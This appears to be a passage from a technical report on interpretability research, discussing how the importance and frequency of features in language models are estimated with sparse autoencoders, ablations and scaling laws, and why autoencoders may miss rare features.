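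For these features, curvature is a very good guide to which removals change the output most. A rank correlation doesn't show whether curvature also predicts the size of the change, and the approximation should fail there when errors are large. The experiment removed 57 features in one layer one at a time, so it doesn't measure interactions between them. The outcome also includes both changes that improve the predictions and changes that worsen them. A method based on slopes did better at estimating the size of a feature's effect on a chosen objective, with a correlation of 0.987.

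At a larger scale, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested all 16,384 latents of an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2. The experiment ablated each latent at the point in a text where it was most active and measured the change in the following predictions. About 11% of the latents (own arithmetic) had no substantial effect on any of these predictions even there and were excluded, which left 14,565. Because the test uses only the strongest activations, it comes closer to measuring a latent's largest effect in a single occurrence than its average effect.

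The measured effect also depends on the autoencoder. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines latents that correspond to one token. Removing such a latent lowered the token's score in all eight conditions tested, and did more damage than removing a random latent with similar activation. But in one family of autoencoders, the token usually still ranked high after the removal, which suggests that other latents carried much of the same information. The measured importance of a concept could therefore differ between two autoencoders for similar layers.

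The measured importance of a feature also depends on the model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues ablated a single context neuron, one that responds to the kind of text being read. The loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model probably spread the information over more neurons, so that removing one no longer removed the feature. This is a likelier explanation than context being 40 times less useful in the larger model.

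### Estimating the frequency curve

Frequency should be easier to measure than importance because it only requires counting, though one must first know what to count. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) tried two ways of measuring frequency in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, but did not trust either.

The first attempt was to count how often each latent in an autoencoder is active and sort the latents by frequency. The second used neural scaling laws, on the speculative assumption that a model's loss falls with size because larger models learn rarer features. If the loss falls as 1/N^α with the number of parameters N, this assumption implies that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). The table compares the results with the token counts of Liu and colleagues. The last column was calculated for this report.

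| What the estimate uses | Frequency falls with rank as | 100th feature ÷ 10,000th |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with 32,000 latents | i^(−0.57) | about 14 |
| Autoencoder with 16,000 latents | i^(−0.74) | about 30 |
| Tokens | roughly i^(−1) | about 100 |
| Scaling law with α = 0.07 | i^(−1.07) | about 140 |
| Scaling law with α = 0.34 | i^(−1.34) | about 480 |

Michaud and colleagues read the two autoencoder slopes as α ≈ 0.5 to 0.7, above the 0.07 to 0.34 from scaling laws. But their formula has 1 + α in the exponent, so the slopes give α between −0.43 and −0.26 (own arithmetic), which is below the scaling-law range.

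The difference matters for the phase diagrams because Guo and colleagues found a clear division between represented and dropped features only when frequencies fell no faster than about i^(−1). The estimates lie on both sides of that value.

Michaud and colleagues also explain why latents may not match a network's features. One latent may stand for a combination of features, or a specific latent may activate in place of a general one on some inputs. An autoencoder may also use many latents to cover one multi-dimensional feature, such as a circle. In their simulation of an extreme case, a single feature of this kind took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. When the toy features also varied in strength, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders used only about two latents per dimension.

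### Rare features are harder to find

Michaud and colleagues argue that autoencoders should find common features first. If every feature has the same strength, learning one lowers the loss in proportion to its frequency, so N latents should go to the N most frequent features. They note that this agrees with Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which dictionaries learned features for concepts roughly in order of frequency.

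Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common ones share latents. In autoencoders for image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a failure for a rare concept, birds with purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for the matched latent showed such a bird. *Position* (2025), which examines whether repeated training finds the same features, reports that a feature's frequency correlates with its reproducibility, more strongly in larger dictionaries.

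The order isn't strict, though. Two thirds of the single-token latents in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, 2.5 times the baseline share. The most common tokens may be less likely to get a single-token latent.

### Dropped or missed

In the toy model, researchers can check whether the network dropped a feature by looking at the feature's vector. In a real model, they have only the features that a method such as an autoencoder recovered. If no latent corresponds to a concept, either the model doesn't represent the concept or the autoencoder missed it. Researchers can't use the concept's frequency to tell which, because a network is more likely to drop rare features when all features are equally important, and an autoencoder is also more likely to miss them.

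The autoencoder has an importance schedule of its own, which comes from its objective. Suppose a feature with probability p adds a vector of length s to the activations, at right angles to all others. With the common objective described above, learning the feature lowers the autoencoder's loss by

p (s − λ/2)²

as long as s is above λ/2, and by nothing otherwise (own arithmetic). At λ = 0.1, a feature of length 0.2 has to be 40 times as frequent as one of length 1 to be equally worth learning. The formula doesn't include the feature's effect on the model's predictions. If researchers rank the recovered features by that effect, they are ranking a list that the autoencoder has already filtered by frequency and size.

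Autoencoders trained to preserve the output select features by a more relevant criterion, but they still have a sparsity setting, and a wrong setting can change the features they learn. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this on synthetic data, including a case with 50 known features in 40 dimensions. According to *Position*, an autoencoder limited to fewer latents per input than there are active features merges some true features or ignores them.

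Sometimes other evidence shows that a feature missing from the dictionary is still present in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, so it had the information in some form, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million latents. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024 for a model trained on chess games. Autoencoders reached a coverage score of 0.48 for a list of board properties, while probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a named property, reached 0.98 on the same activations. By these scores, nearly all of what an observer might have counted as dropped was present (own arithmetic).

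The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also be important to the model. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing it severely disrupted the model, at least in the main stream of activations. An importance curve based only on recovered features would omit this part.

Probes aren't limited to the features an autoencoder finds, but someone has to name each property in advance, so probes can't supply a complete list of features. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the property. Shi and colleagues point out that a suitable readout can recover combinations of features even from some random networks, which were never trained to represent them.

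Researchers could test an estimation method by training toy networks with several importance schedules and checking whether the method recovers each schedule from the activations alone. Bereska and colleagues did part of this by estimating the amount of superposition under a single schedule. The equivalent test for language models requires a trained network whose features are known independently of any recovery method. Shi and colleagues list building such a network as an open problem.
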